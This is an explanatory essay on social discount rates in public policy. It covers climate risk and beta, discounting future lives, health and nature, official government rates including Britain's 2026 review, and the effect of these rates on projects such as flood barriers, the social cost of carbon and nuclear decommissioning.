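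Nordhaus is right that an infinite value can't guide policy, but a finite value can be just as fragile. The £26 in the table depends on a 1-in-400 chance that nobody can measure. His point that governments would respond is reassuring only if they learn about the danger early enough, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long after emissions stop.

The theorem also concerns a pound that is certain to reach the survivors, and cutting emissions may not provide that certainty. Explicit models of climate tipping points give large but finite effects. Simon Dietz and colleagues, whom Freeman and Groom cite, found in 2021 that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance that they more than double it.

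### Do emission cuts pay most in rich or poor futures?

If the main uncertainty is how much damage warming will do, cutting emissions works as insurance and has a negative beta. If the main uncertainty is how fast the economy will grow, the beta is positive, because a richer world has more to lose and probably emits more carbon.

The 2023 version of DICE uses a beta of 0.5. With a safe rate of 2% and a market premium of 5%, this gives a near-term discount rate of 4.5% for climate investments. In *The Climate Beta* (2018), Simon Dietz, Christian Gollier and Louise Kessler estimated a beta close to 1 for horizons of up to about a century, because uncertainty about technological progress outweighed uncertainty about the climate. Their result depends on how their model represents damage. The insurance argument is strongest for catastrophic warming, which could itself make future generations poor.

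A positive beta raises the discount rate, but it doesn't necessarily make climate policy less valuable. In the earlier example, people in a century have a 90% chance of consuming four times as much as we do and a 10% chance of consuming half as much. Preventing £100 of damage in either case is worth about £40 today, at a discount rate of 0.9%. If damage is instead proportional to consumption, the same policy prevents £400 of damage in the rich future and £50 in the poor one. The discount rate rises to 1.6%, but the policy is worth £76 today, because the expected damage it prevents has risen from £100 to £365. Dietz, Gollier and Kessler found the same pattern in their model. An analyst who raises the discount rate because emission cuts prevent the most damage in rich futures must also count that greater damage in the expected benefits.

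## Are future lives, health and nature discounted like money?

In the 1980s the White House budget office suggested that agencies use a 10% discount rate. At that rate, if preventing a death today is worth $8 million, preventing one in a hundred years is worth $581, according to Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell's *On discounting regulatory benefits*. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, two critics of discounting, point out that even at 5%, the deaths of a billion people in 500 years would count for less than one death now. They and others object that a death is just as bad if it happens later.

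Economic growth doesn't justify discounting future lives. People who are richer than we are will benefit less from an extra pound, but there is no reason to think they will benefit less from staying alive.

### The value of a statistical life

Analysts study how people trade money against small risks of death, using the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, the prices of safer products, and surveys. Suppose workers accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying in return for an extra $600. Ten thousand such workers receive $6 million in total, and on average one of them dies. Economists call the $6 million the value of a statistical life. Sunstein and Rowell consider the name misleading because the evidence is about how people value small risks, not whole lives.

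### Delayed risks and later people

In 1999 the law professor Richard Revesz argued that regulators were confusing two kinds of future harm. In one kind, the harm comes long after the exposure, as with someone who drinks water containing arsenic today and may die of cancer decades later. Most people would rather fall ill later than sooner, so Revesz thought regulators should discount such delayed risks to some extent. But the main analysis for EPA's 2001 rule on arsenic in drinking water counted a death decades after exposure the same as an immediate one.

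But he saw no reason to use the market rate. Someone who invests $100 at 3.5% has about $200 after twenty years, but nobody can save a year of healthy life and get two years back. One study of how people discount risks to their own health found a rate of about 2%. Even that may be too high for some choices. Hayden Holmes, a health economist quoted in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, thinks many people would accept slightly worse health now for better health in old age.

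The other kind of harm falls on people who are not yet born, so no individual lives through the delay before it. A ten-year-old who dies in 2040 loses as much as a ten-year-old who dies today, and Revesz found no good argument for counting the later death for less. Surveys of the public have produced conflicting results. In one by Maureen Cropper and colleagues, people treated saving one life today as equal to saving 45 in a hundred years. In another, by Shane Frederick, most people said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad.

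Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin had already found a difficulty with discounting costs but not lives. Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves one life whenever it starts. At 3%, postponing it for ten years lowers the present value of the cost to £744,000, while the life still counts in full. Each further delay looks better still, so the programme never starts. Revesz replied that environmental problems often become more expensive or irreversible if governments leave them alone. That is true of many pollutants, but not of every problem that life-saving programmes address. Discounting lives at a small positive rate doesn't remove the difficulty if analysts rank programmes by cost per life saved, because delay keeps lowering that figure as long as the rate for lives is below the rate for costs. But if they value the life in money and choose the starting date with the largest net benefit,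 even a small positive rate for lives eventually makes further delay lose more than it saves.

### Is only the money discounted?

Sunstein and Rowell reply to Revesz that agencies never discount lives, because they convert risks into money before discounting. If people drink arsenic today and may fall ill in twenty years, the agency can ask what they would pay now to avoid the risk. Their answers already account for the delay, so the agency has nothing left to discount. If people will drink the arsenic in twenty years, the agency should use what they would pay then, and can discount that amount like any other money spent in twenty years.

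Sunstein and Rowell imagine a generation with no successors, to keep fairness between generations out of the argument. The reply works well in that case if people understand the risks, because the same people pay for protection and benefit from it.

The argument that agencies discount money, not lives, works less well for people who are not yet born. If preventing a death is valued at $8 million, then at a 3% discount rate, preventing one in a century is worth about $416,000 today. An agency that discounts this way will prefer a rule that prevents one death now to one that prevents 19 deaths in a hundred years. Describing the $416,000 as money doesn't change which people the agency protects. Sunstein and Rowell concede that perhaps nobody will invest the savings for later generations, which weakens the opportunity-cost argument, and they leave the fairness of the result to a separate analysis.

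The calculation also contradicts the reasoning behind it. If what matters is what people would pay in 2126, the analyst needs the value of a statistical life in 2126. People four times richer than we are will probably pay much more than we would to avoid the same risk. An analyst who discounts today's $8 million is using our willingness to pay instead of theirs. So the reply holds only if the value of a statistical life rises over time.

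### How fast the value of health should rise

The Ramsey rule implies a rate of increase. Suppose an extra year in good health brings the same well-being, h, whenever someone lives it. Its value in money is h divided by the well-being that one more pound brings:

h / u′(c) = h × c^η

If consumption per person grows at rate g, this value grows at ηg. Discounting it at δ + ηg cancels that growth, leaving a net discount rate of δ. If life also becomes more enjoyable as people get richer, the value grows faster than ηg.

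Britain reached much the same result by discounting health at a lower rate than other effects. Analysts there measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury told them to discount health effects at 1.5% and everything else at 3.5%. For health, it left out the two percentage points that account for growing wealth, because an extra year of life does not bring less well-being as incomes rise. Raising the value of a QALY by 2% a year and discounting it at 3.5% has about the same effect.

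Freeman and Groom recommended the second method in their 2026 review, with a single set of discount rates for health and everything else. Here is what a QALY worth £100,000 now would be worth today if it came later:

| Method | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 health rates, fixed value | £64,000 | £27,600 |
| February 2026 standard rates, value rises 2% a year | £64,500 | £36,800 |
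| 2026 review's standard rates, value rises 2% a year | £74,600 | £56,300 |
| 2026 review's standard rates, fixed value | £41,200 | £7,800 |

The reviewers write that changing the method while keeping the old rates would make no material difference, which is true over 30 years but not over 100. The Treasury's health rates fell more slowly than its standard rates, so the gap between them shrank from 2 percentage points to about 1.4 after year 75. A health value that keeps rising by 2% a year and is discounted at the standard rates therefore ends up higher than a constant value discounted at the health rates.

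One reason for the change is that some experts the reviewers consulted could not tell whether the 1.5% rate applied only to QALYs or also to sums of money connected with health. An analyst who raised the monetary value of a QALY by 2% a year and then discounted it at 1.5% would account for growing wealth twice. A QALY in a hundred years would then be worth about 60% more than one today.

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. If departments adopted the single rate but forgot to raise the value of a QALY over time, a QALY in a century would count for less than a third as much as under the old health rates. Freeman and Groom say their expert panels worried about this because the schedules of rising values do not yet exist. They suggest an increase of about 2% a year until someone has estimated how willingness to pay for health responds to income. That estimate will matter a great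 deal, since if the value rose by 1% a year, the £56,300 in the table would be £21,000.

British practice has been inconsistent even without such mistakes. NICE, the health advisory body, discounts both costs and health effects at 3.5%. Maloney and Afentou report in *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* that it allows 1.5% in exceptional cases, mainly for treatments that may be cures. In an ordinary NICE appraisal, a QALY gained 30 years from now counts for 36% of one gained today, whereas it counted for 64% under the Treasury's health rate.

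Rising values settle much, but not all, of the dispute between Revesz and his critics. The old health rate of 1.5% consisted of one percentage point for catastrophic risk and half a point for pure time preference. That half point discounts health itself, a practice that Revesz objected to and that Sunstein and Rowell say nobody follows. For their reply to hold for future generations, a government also has to set the rate of pure time preference, δ, to zero.

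### A habitat that becomes more valuable

Factories can make more of most goods as the economy grows, but nobody can make more ancient woodland. If people have more and more of everything else, they will probably give up more of it for the woodland that remains. Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner worked out how much more in 2007. In their model, well-being depends on ordinary consumption, C, and the natural environment, E. The value of one more unit of nature, measured in consumption, is proportional to

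(C / E)^(1/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily consumption can take the place of nature. The value of nature therefore rises each year by about

(g_C − g_E) / σ

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of consumption and of nature. It rises fastest if the economy is growing, nature is shrinking, and consumption is a poor replacement.

Suppose a marsh will provide benefits worth £100,000 next year and could go on providing them forever. A developer's plan to drain it would bring a net gain of £4 million today. The discount rate is 3%, and consumption per person grows by 1.5% a year. The marsh is worth £100,000 divided by the difference between the discount rate and the yearly rise in its value:

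| Assumption | Yearly rise in value | Value of the marsh today |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0% | £3.3 million |
| σ = 1.25, other marshes stay the same | 1.2% | £5.6 million |
| σ = 1.25, marshland shrinks by 0.5% a year | 1.6% | £7.1 million |
| σ = 0.5, other marshes stay the same | 3% | No upper limit |

The analysis favours keeping the marsh in every row except the one without the adjustment, where it favours draining it. When σ is 0.5, the value rises at the discount rate, so each future year adds about £97,000 to the total.

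In 2008, Sterner and Martin Persson added a natural good to Nordhaus's DICE model, with a σ of 0.5. They found that the good's rising price could justify cutting emissions about as much as Stern's low discount rate did, without any change to Nordhaus's rate. But the result depends heavily on σ. Moritz Drupp and colleagues have since pooled hundreds of surveys of what people would pay for nature, and estimate that willingness to pay rises by about 0.8% when income rises by 1%. In Hoel and Sterner's model that percentage is 1/σ, so σ is about 1.25. At that value, the price of nature still rises fast enough to justify saving the marsh, but less than half as fast as it does with Sterner and Persson's σ. The surveys mostly cover modest changes, however, and people may find nature harder to replace once little of it is left.

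Raising the value before discounting is called relative price adjustment. The alternative, dual discounting, keeps the value fixed and applies a lower rate to nature than to everything else. If the value rises by 1.2% a year, discounting a fixed value at 1.8% gives the same £5.6 million. Freeman and Groom accept that neither method is objectively correct, since a careful analyst gets the same answer from both, but they prefer to adjust the value. So do Drupp and many other economists in a joint 2024 paper in *Science*. Of the 73 people who answered the question in the British review's survey, a third wanted a different discount rate for environmental projects and 55% did not. None of the 11 invited experts wanted one, though three were unsure.

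HM Treasury's *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021) had also rejected a separate environmental rate, as an imprecise way to allow for scarcity. This seems right, because a single environmental rate would treat a common kind of grassland and a disappearing coral reef as if they were becoming scarce at the same speed.

Analysts need estimates of how fast values will rise to adjust them, and some respondents to the review said they often have none. They may then leave the value fixed because that seems cautious. But in Hoel and Sterner's formula, a fixed value means either that nature is growing as fast as the economy or that consumption can perfectly replace it. Few analysts would defend either assumption for a marsh, and even a rough increase of 1% a year would raise its value from £3.3 million to £5 million.

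### When no price is high enough

Draining a marsh is hard to reverse, and a present value based on average benefits can miss how much this matters. Suppose nobody yet knows whether a marsh is worth £1 million or £6 million, and each is equally likely. The average is £3.5 million, so draining it for a gain of £4 million looks worthwhile. Now suppose ecologists will know the answer in ten years and the developer can wait. If the marsh turns out to be worth £1 million, it is drained then, and the delayed development and ten years of the marsh's benefits are together worth £3.2 million today. If it turns out to be worth £6 million, the government keeps it. Waiting is therefore worth £4.6 million on average, more than the £4 million from draining now. An analyst can include this in the calculation, but only by comparing waiting with both draining the marsh now and keeping it permanently.

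Some losses are too large for any amount of consumption to make up. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that consumption and nature both stand at 1 today, and that well-being depends on

2CE / (C + E)

which is also 1 today. If a fifth of nature disappears, consumption has to rise by a third to leave people as well off as before. If two-fifths disappears, consumption has to triple. If half disappears, no increase is enough, because well-being stays below 1 however large C becomes. With a σ above 1, enough extra consumption can make up for any loss of nature, so the choice of σ decides in advance whether such a limit exists. Surveys about small losses cannot show which is right for large ones. Where analysts suspect a limit, a government may do better to protect a minimum amount of nature than to search for its price.

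The value of a statistical life has a similar limit. People who want $600 to bear a 1-in-10,000 risk of death do not necessarily want $3 million to bear a one-in-two risk. Many would refuse any amount, and money is of little use to someone certain to die. The $6 million figure is reasonable for a rule that slightly reduces the arsenic in millions of people's water. It is much less useful for assessing a waste store that might one day kill most of the people in the nearest town.

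## Which rates do governments use for long-horizon decisions?

A finance ministry or budget office usually sets the discount rate for all government analysts, so that two departments bidding for the same money cannot value the same future benefit differently. In Britain, the Treasury's guidance covers regulations as well as spending. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have also adopted it, and charities may have to follow it when they bid for central government money.

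Here are some official rules, with what £1 million due in a century is worth under each:

| Rule | First years | Later years | Extra rule for future generations | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2003 to October 2026 | 3.5% | 3% from year 31, 2.5% from year 76 | Second calculation without pure time preference | £51,000 |
| UK, proposed by the 2026 review | 3% | 2.5% from year 31, 2.25% from year 76 | Undiscounted yearly figures | £78,000 |
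| US, 2003, restored in 2025 | 3% and 7% | No change | Optional extra test at a lower rate | £52,000 and £1,150 |
| US, 2023 to January 2025 | 2% | Falls gradually | None beyond the falling rate | More than £138,000 |
| New Zealand, 2024, non-commercial projects | 2% | 1.5% from year 31, 1% after year 100 | None beyond the falling rate | £195,000 |
| Norway, 2014 | 4% | 3% from year 41, 2% from year 76 | None beyond the falling rate | £45,000 |
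| European Commission, 2021 | 3% | No change | Optional test with a declining rate | £52,000 |

In Britain, ministers set the overall level of spending separately, so a lower rate doesn't give departments more money. Freeman and Groom therefore describe a change in the rate as a zero-sum game. If a lower rate helps a sea wall win funding from a fixed budget, some project with earlier benefits loses out. Regulation is different because companies and their customers pay most of the costs, so a lower rate can justify stricter rules without displacing others. This may be one reason discount rates have caused more political conflict in the United States, where they mainly affect regulation.

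### Britain before 2003

In 1967 the Treasury told nationalised industries, such as coal and rail, to use a discount rate of 8%, roughly the return that private companies sought on low-risk projects. These industries were earning much less than private companies, and the Treasury wanted to stop them from investing in projects that a private company would reject. It raised the rate to 10% in 1969, partly because of evidence about the rates private companies used and partly because resources were short after the 1967 devaluation of the pound. At 10%, £1 million due in a century is worth £73 today.

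The Treasury then extended the 10% rate to all public investment, although it had derived the figure from the circumstances of nationalised industries. Academics were already debating whether to use social time preference instead. The economist Michael Spackman, quoted by Freeman and Groom, thinks a Treasury official's criticism of the idea in 1966 shows that the department had not yet mastered all the technical issues.

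By 1980 the Treasury considered 5% the right rate, based on a projection of companies' pre-tax returns, but departments agreed to use 7% for most public services because their analysts tended to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. A department could use 5% if experience showed that it could assess a project's effects objectively, or if it was only comparing different ways of producing the same thing.

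Adding two percentage points to the discount rate was a clumsy correction for optimism. It cut a benefit due in one year by about 2% and one due in 50 years by 61%, even if analysts had exaggerated both equally. It also did almost nothing to correct underestimated building costs, because those come at the start. The Treasury dropped the extra two points in 1982.

All of these rates measured opportunity cost. By 2003 Britain had sold most of its nationalised industries, so the original reason for copying private companies had weakened. That year the Treasury switched to social time preference and cut the standard rate from 6% to 3.5%. It also introduced lower rates for later years, as the UK government describes. Many other governments followed.

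*Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* (Freeman, Groom and Spackman, 2018) reviewed the method for the Treasury. The Treasury kept the 3.5% rate but from 2018 limited net present value calculations to 125 years.

Britain also had a special rule for future generations. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* applied it to proposals with effects more than 50 years away and very large, practically irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. A waste store that leaves a permanent hazard might qualify. For these proposals, analysts repeated the calculation with pure time preference set to zero, which gave rates of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.57% from year 31 and 2.14% from year 76. A benefit of £1 million due in a century was then worth £77,000 instead of £51,000. If the project passed only in the second calculation, ministers could see that the decision depended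 on pure time preference.

### What Britain changed in 2026

HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) traces the latest change to a wider 2025 review of the Green Book, in which several stakeholders raised concerns about discounting. Freeman and Groom reported in June 2026. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut from 3.5% to 3% in his Budget statement, and HM Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October.

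According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, leaving three that they did not accept. They agreed to the 3% headline rate and to a review every five years. The university did not identify those three. The reviewers also made proposals on how analysts should treat distant years, health, social insurance and fairness between generations, which the headline rate alone does not determine.

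For standard projects, they proposed 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. These rates are half a percentage point below the 2003 schedule for the first 75 years and a quarter of a point below it after that. For social insurance projects, such as pandemic defences, all three rates would be 1.5 points lower.

The proposed standard rates are almost the same as the old rates without pure time preference. If the Treasury applied them in full, every benefit due in a century would count for about as much as it previously did in the special test for future generations. Freeman and Groom wanted to replace that test with undiscounted yearly figures.

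Undiscounted figures show ministers when people gain or lose, but not whether the decision depends on pure time preference. Subtracting half a percentage point from each of the proposed rates raises the present value of £1 million due in a century from £78,000 to £127,000. Publishing both values would be easy for the few projects where the difference matters.

The reviewers proposed a single schedule for health and everything else, but it could take longer to apply to decisions about medicines because NICE sets its own rates. In York Health Economics Consortium's discussion of the cut, Hayden Holmes said it was unclear what NICE's rate is based on. He also contrasted the Treasury's 3% with a yield of about 5% on five-year government bonds. The bond yield includes inflation and the Treasury's rate does not, so this comparison overstates the gap.

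A lower discount rate makes private finance look more expensive, even when the contract stays the same. Under private finance, a company pays for a building and the government repays it through a yearly charge. Suppose a company spends £100 million on a hospital and sets the charge at £7.3 million a year, so that it earns 6% a year after inflation over 30 years. The present value of the government's payments is £134 million at a discount rate of 3.5% and £142 million at 3%.

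Comparing either figure with the £100 million cost of building the hospital directly would be misleading, because the company also takes on some of the risk. It usually bears the risk of construction going wrong, then receives very safe payments. The government keeps most of the later risk, since it owes the same charge even if fewer patients use the hospital than expected. Freeman and Groom want the company's return and the government's discount rate to reflect the risks each side bears, but leave the Treasury to decide whether this is practical.

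They would not apply the standard schedule to nuclear decommissioning or to the largest and most complex projects, which could themselves alter economic growth. For these, they want analysts to directly estimate the effects on people's welfare.

### Two rates in the United States

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version asked them to calculate net benefits twice, at 3% and at 7%. The 7% rate, OMB's estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, was meant for regulations that mainly reduce investment. The 3% rate, based on government bond yields, was meant for regulations that mainly reduce consumption, for example by raising prices. Agencies often cannot tell which effect will be larger, so they report both results.

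A regulation whose benefits arrive decades later can easily pass at a 3% discount rate and fail at 7%. Reporting both results shows that the choice of rate decides the outcome, but it also lets officials emphasise whichever result suits them.

For regulations with important effects on later generations, agencies may add a third calculation at a lower but positive rate. OMB's reasons in 2003 were that impatience about one's own life doesn't justify discounting what happens to others, and that the right rate becomes more uncertain further into the future. Uncertainty is a reason to use a lower rate for all distant benefits, so it is odd that OMB made the third calculation optional and kept 3% and 7% as the main rates.

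In November 2023 OMB replaced both rates with a single rate of 2%. It again based the rate on ten-year government bond yields, but used the 30 years to 2022, when interest rates had mostly been lower. To account for lost investment, agencies were to adjust the costs themselves, using the shadow price of capital, instead of applying a second discount rate. OMB also published a schedule of lower rates for the distant future.

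The new version lasted just over a year. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version as part of a deregulation programme. The order contained no new estimate of interest rates, so the restored 3% is still based on bond yields from the 30 years before 2003, which include the high interest rates of the 1980s. There is a reasonable case for a rate above 2%, for example to allow for risk, but such old data do little to support it.

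OMB also publishes Circular A-94, which covers federal spending. Every year OMB updates the rates in Appendix C, which reflect what the government pays to borrow. Agencies use these rates to decide, for example, whether to lease or buy a building, or which of two programmes achieves the same result more cheaply. The rates do not apply to regulation, so updating them doesn't change how an agency values the benefits of a climate rule.

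### How other governments allow for risk

Norway's 4% gives distant benefits less weight than most of the other rules do, but part of it is an allowance for risk. Several other governments also add a risk premium to a safe rate:

| Rule | Safe rate | Addition for risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2013 | 2.5% | 2% | 4.5% |
| France, 2021 | 1.2% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Netherlands, 2015 | 0% | 3% | 3% |
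| Netherlands, 2020 | −1% | 3.25% | 2.25% |
| Norway, 2014 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 4% |
| UK, 2026 review | 2% | 1% | 3% |

The 2015 Dutch rate and the rate in the British review are both 3%, but they are made up differently. The Dutch rate was entirely an allowance for risk, whereas 2 percentage points of the British rate would apply even to a project without systematic risk. Both rules discount the benefits of an ordinary road at 3%. But if analysts could leave out the allowance for risk when a project's benefits are unrelated to the economy, they would discount those benefits at 0% under the Dutch rule and 2% under the British one.

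The French rule adjusts the addition for each project by multiplying it by the project's beta. The totals in the table are for a beta of 1. With a beta of 0.5, the 2021 rate would be 2.2%, and £1 million due in 50 years would be worth £337,000 instead of £207,000.

The French rule of 2013 was also unusual in raising the addition for risk after 2070, from 2% to 3%, as the safe rate fell from 2.5% to 1.5%. A project with a beta of 1 therefore kept the same rate of 4.5%, while the rate for a safe project fell by the full percentage point. A rising addition reflects the effects of lasting uncertainty about growth better than a flat one does.

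The Dutch working group of 2020 recommended two further rates besides the standard 2.25%. It recommended 1.6% for costs that stay much the same whatever happens to the economy, such as dyke maintenance, and this lower rate makes them count for more. For benefits that rise and fall more sharply than the economy, it recommended 2.9%. This is simpler than estimating a beta for every project, though analysts still have to classify each cost and benefit.

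Analysts don't always use this freedom. Freeman and Groom understand that departments abroad have used official betas inconsistently at best, even those that would have gained from a lower rate. This was one reason they recommended adding the same amount to the discount rate for almost all British projects.

The European Commission has the simplest rule. Its guidance for assessing new EU laws sets a rate of 3%, down from 4% before 2021, without separate parts for growth, risk or time preference. Analysts may test a declining rate for effects more than 30 years away if they can justify it. A single rate is easy to apply across 27 countries, but it means a poor country expected to catch up quickly gets the same rate as a rich one expected to grow slowly.

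### New Zealand's split

New Zealand made one of the largest recent changes. A December 2021 report on government budgets and the environment, published by the country's independent environmental watchdog, helped prompt a review of the discount rate (Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, 2024). The standard rate was then 5%, at which £1 million due in a century is worth £7,600 today.

New Zealand Treasury's *How should NZ govt discount future payoffs* (2024) considers whether to replace the constant discount rate with a declining, hyperbolic one, and whether to base the rate on time preference or opportunity cost. These choices affect each other to some extent, because the evidence for a declining rate may come from interest rates or from growth forecasts, which don't have to decline at the same speed.

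In October 2024 the Treasury adopted both approaches. Non-commercial projects, such as a nature reserve or a new regulation, get a time preference rate of 2%, which later falls to 1.5% and then 1%. Commercial projects, which sell something in competition with private companies, get an opportunity cost rate of 8%. The Commissioner wrote to the Treasury that month that the outcome was good for the environment and for the country as a whole.

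A sensible argument for the split is that a state-owned company selling electricity can draw customers and capital away from private rivals, so it should have to earn the same return. The British Treasury reasoned the same way in 1967. But the two rates are so far apart that a project's classification matters a great deal. A benefit of £1 million due in a century is worth £195,000 if the project is non-commercial and £455 if it is commercial. A dam that sells power and also protects a town from floods could reasonably belong in either group. New Zealand reduces this problem by asking for non-commercial projects to be tested at 8% too, although very few benefits a century away would be large enough to matter at that rate.

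### Why the rules differ

Countries' rates differ partly because governments set them in different years and rarely update them, so even countries that use the same method can have different rates. The Dutch working group met in 2020, when inflation-adjusted interest rates were below zero. If it had started from the 2% that British bonds yielded in June 2026 and made the same addition for risk, its standard rate would have been 5.25% instead of 2.25%. Britain kept its 3.5% rate long after growth had slowed.

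If the discount rate changes every year, a project can pass one year and fail the next, and departments cannot compare new appraisals with old ones. Reviewing the rate every five years seems a reasonable compromise between keeping it current and keeping it stable.

Governments also use their discount rates for different purposes. In Britain, a low rate moves money between projects within a budget. In the United States, a low rate can justify regulations that companies oppose, so a president who wants fewer regulations has a reason to prefer a high rate. The American rate changed between November 2023 and January 2025 without any change in the economics of discounting.

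Even governments that agree on the theory have to choose how complicated the rule should be. French analysts can give each project its own rate, which British analysts mostly cannot do. One respondent to the British survey made a practical case for simpler rules, writing "Don't let the ideal be the enemy of the useful". Someone can accept the French argument and still prefer the British approach because they think officials will estimate betas badly, or choose them to get the answer they want.

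Governments copy one another's discount rates, so ten countries with similar schedules may provide little more evidence for those rates than the first one did. Many governments adopted declining rates after Britain did so in 2003, and Britain had relied on a study of American bonds. Freeman and Groom nonetheless count other governments' guidance as evidence for their safe rate of 2%.

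## How much does the choice of rate change long-term public investment?

Suppose a flood barrier costs £100 million now and prevents £3.5 million of damage a year for the next 125 years. The benefits add up to £437.5 million before discounting. Whether the barrier is worth building depends on the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Benefits today | Result | Years until benefits cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
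| 7% | £50.0 million | Fails by £50.0 million | Never |
| 3.5% | £98.6 million | Fails by £1.4 million | Never |
| UK schedule from 2003 | £104.3 million | Passes by £4.3 million | 95 |
| 3% | £113.8 million | Passes by £13.8 million | 66 |
| UK schedule proposed in June 2026 | £121.5 million | Passes by £21.5 million | 62 |
| 2% | £160.3 million | Passes by £60.3 million | 43 |

At a constant discount rate, the barrier's benefits exceed its costs only if the rate is below about 3.45%. Under the old British schedule, which started at 3.5%, the benefits exceeded the costs only because the rate fell after 30 years. American analysts following their 2003 guidance would report both a gain of £13.8 million and a loss of £50 million.

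A change in the rate matters more when the benefits come later. Replacing the old British schedule with the proposed one adds about 5% to the value of a steady benefit that lasts 20 years, 16% to the value of the barrier, and 53% to the value of a single benefit due in a century.

### What a lower rate favours

Now suppose the department has only £100 million and could spend it on road repairs instead, which would bring benefits of £7.5 million a year for 20 years. On the old schedule, the repairs are worth £106.6 million and the barrier £104.3 million, so the department repairs the roads. On the proposed schedule, the repairs are worth £111.6 million and the barrier £121.5 million, so it builds the barrier. If the costs and benefits of all the projects competing for a budget have the same timing, changing the rate cannot change the projects' ranking.

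A lower rate favours projects that cost money early and bring benefits late, but more can go wrong before late benefits arrive. The town behind the barrier might shrink, or a later government might stop maintaining the gates. If there is a 1% chance each year that the benefits end permanently, they have only a 28% chance of lasting 125 years. On the proposed schedule, this risk reduces the barrier's value to £89.5 million, so it fails the cost-benefit test. The road repairs face the same yearly risk for only 20 years, so they are still worth £101.6 million and pass.

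An analyst who left out this risk would overvalue the barrier by £25 million on the old schedule and by £32 million on the proposed one. A lower rate therefore makes it more important to estimate how long benefits will last, but it is still the right rate to use if the estimates allow for the risk.

### The social cost of carbon

American agencies have used the social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations, including efficiency standards for appliances and emission limits for vehicles. To estimate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy with and without an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, then discount the difference in damage. Much of that damage comes long after the emission, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate.

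Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, ran their model 10,000 times with different assumptions about growth, population, emissions, the climate and damage. The EPA published its own estimates in 2023, and *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists them. These are the average values for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars:

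| Near-term discount rate | Rennert and colleagues | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | – |
| 2.5% | $118 | $120 |
| 2% | $185 | $190 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $340 |

A regulation that cuts emissions at a cost of $100 a tonne passes a cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 2.5% and fails at 3%, if it has no other benefits. EPA's estimates of the damage per tonne also rise with the date of the emission, because later emissions add to warming that has already happened and affect a larger economy. At a 2% rate, the estimate for a tonne emitted in 2050 is $310.

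Rennert and colleagues also explained why their preferred estimate of $185 was so much higher than the $44 from an older version of Nordhaus's DICE model. Updating the projections of the economy and the climate raised the estimate to $59, and new evidence on damage raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% added the remaining $105, or 74% of the total increase. That share is so large partly because they changed the rate last, after the other updates had raised the damage it applied to. The rate still made the largest difference in proportional terms, but by a smaller margin. Lowering it multiplied the estimate by 2.3, while the other updates together multiplied it by 1.8.

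Uncertainty about the climate and the economy also matters. At a 2% rate, 90% of the model's results lie between $44 and $413, a wider range than the gap between the averages at 1.5% and 3%. The model covers four kinds of damage: deaths from heat and cold, farming, energy use and sea-level rise. Deaths and farming account for $174 of the $185. EPA (2024) told Vermont's climate council that EPA's own estimates still left out many effects of climate change.

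*Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* compares many published studies and finds that raising pure time preference by one percentage point lowers the estimate by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The 2023 version of DICE uses a near-term rate of 4.5%, and *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* gives its baseline estimate for 2020 as $66. Discounting does not explain the whole gap between this figure and $185, because the two models also calculate damage differently.

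The Cato Institute gives the official American figure as $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden, and attributes much of the change to discount rates. Discount rates do explain much of the rise to $190, but the earlier fall happened mainly because the first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, which took the estimate down to about $7 at the same 3% rate. Its second rate, 7%, reduced the figure further.

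In January 2025 Trump signed an order disbanding the group of agencies that produced the official estimates of the social cost of carbon and withdrawing its guidance. The order also directed agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations. An analysis that leaves it out values climate damage at zero at any discount rate.

Agencies still need a discount rate for other benefits. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, EPA changed the instructions for its air pollution software on 30 September 2025, telling staff to use 3% and 7%. The software still had 2% built in, so staff had to enter the new rates themselves. Freeman and Groom described the 2003 guidance behind those rates as still in force in June 2026.

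British analysts value a tonne of carbon by the cost of meeting the government's emissions targets, not by the discounted damage it causes, so the discount rate has much less influence on the value. They still discount that value when a project prevents the emissions in a later year. Ministers have to decide how much to do for future generations when they set the targets.

### Cleaning up Britain's nuclear sites

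The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that cleans up Britain's oldest nuclear sites, expects the work to last until 2145. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* puts the remaining cost at £271.7 billion in today's prices, or £114.5 billion after discounting. The discounted figure would be £103.5 billion if discount rates were half a percentage point higher and £127.1 billion if they were half a point lower. About £184 billion of the undiscounted cost falls more than 20 years from now, and discounting reduces that part to about £46 billion.

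Changes in interest rates can have a much larger effect. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the discounted cost fell from £237.0 billion to £124.4 billion, although very little of the waste had been removed. The NDA attributed most of the fall to the discount rate. The Treasury's long-term accounting rates had been below zero after inflation, which made distant costs count for more than their full amount. Interest rates then rose, and the accounting rates became positive.

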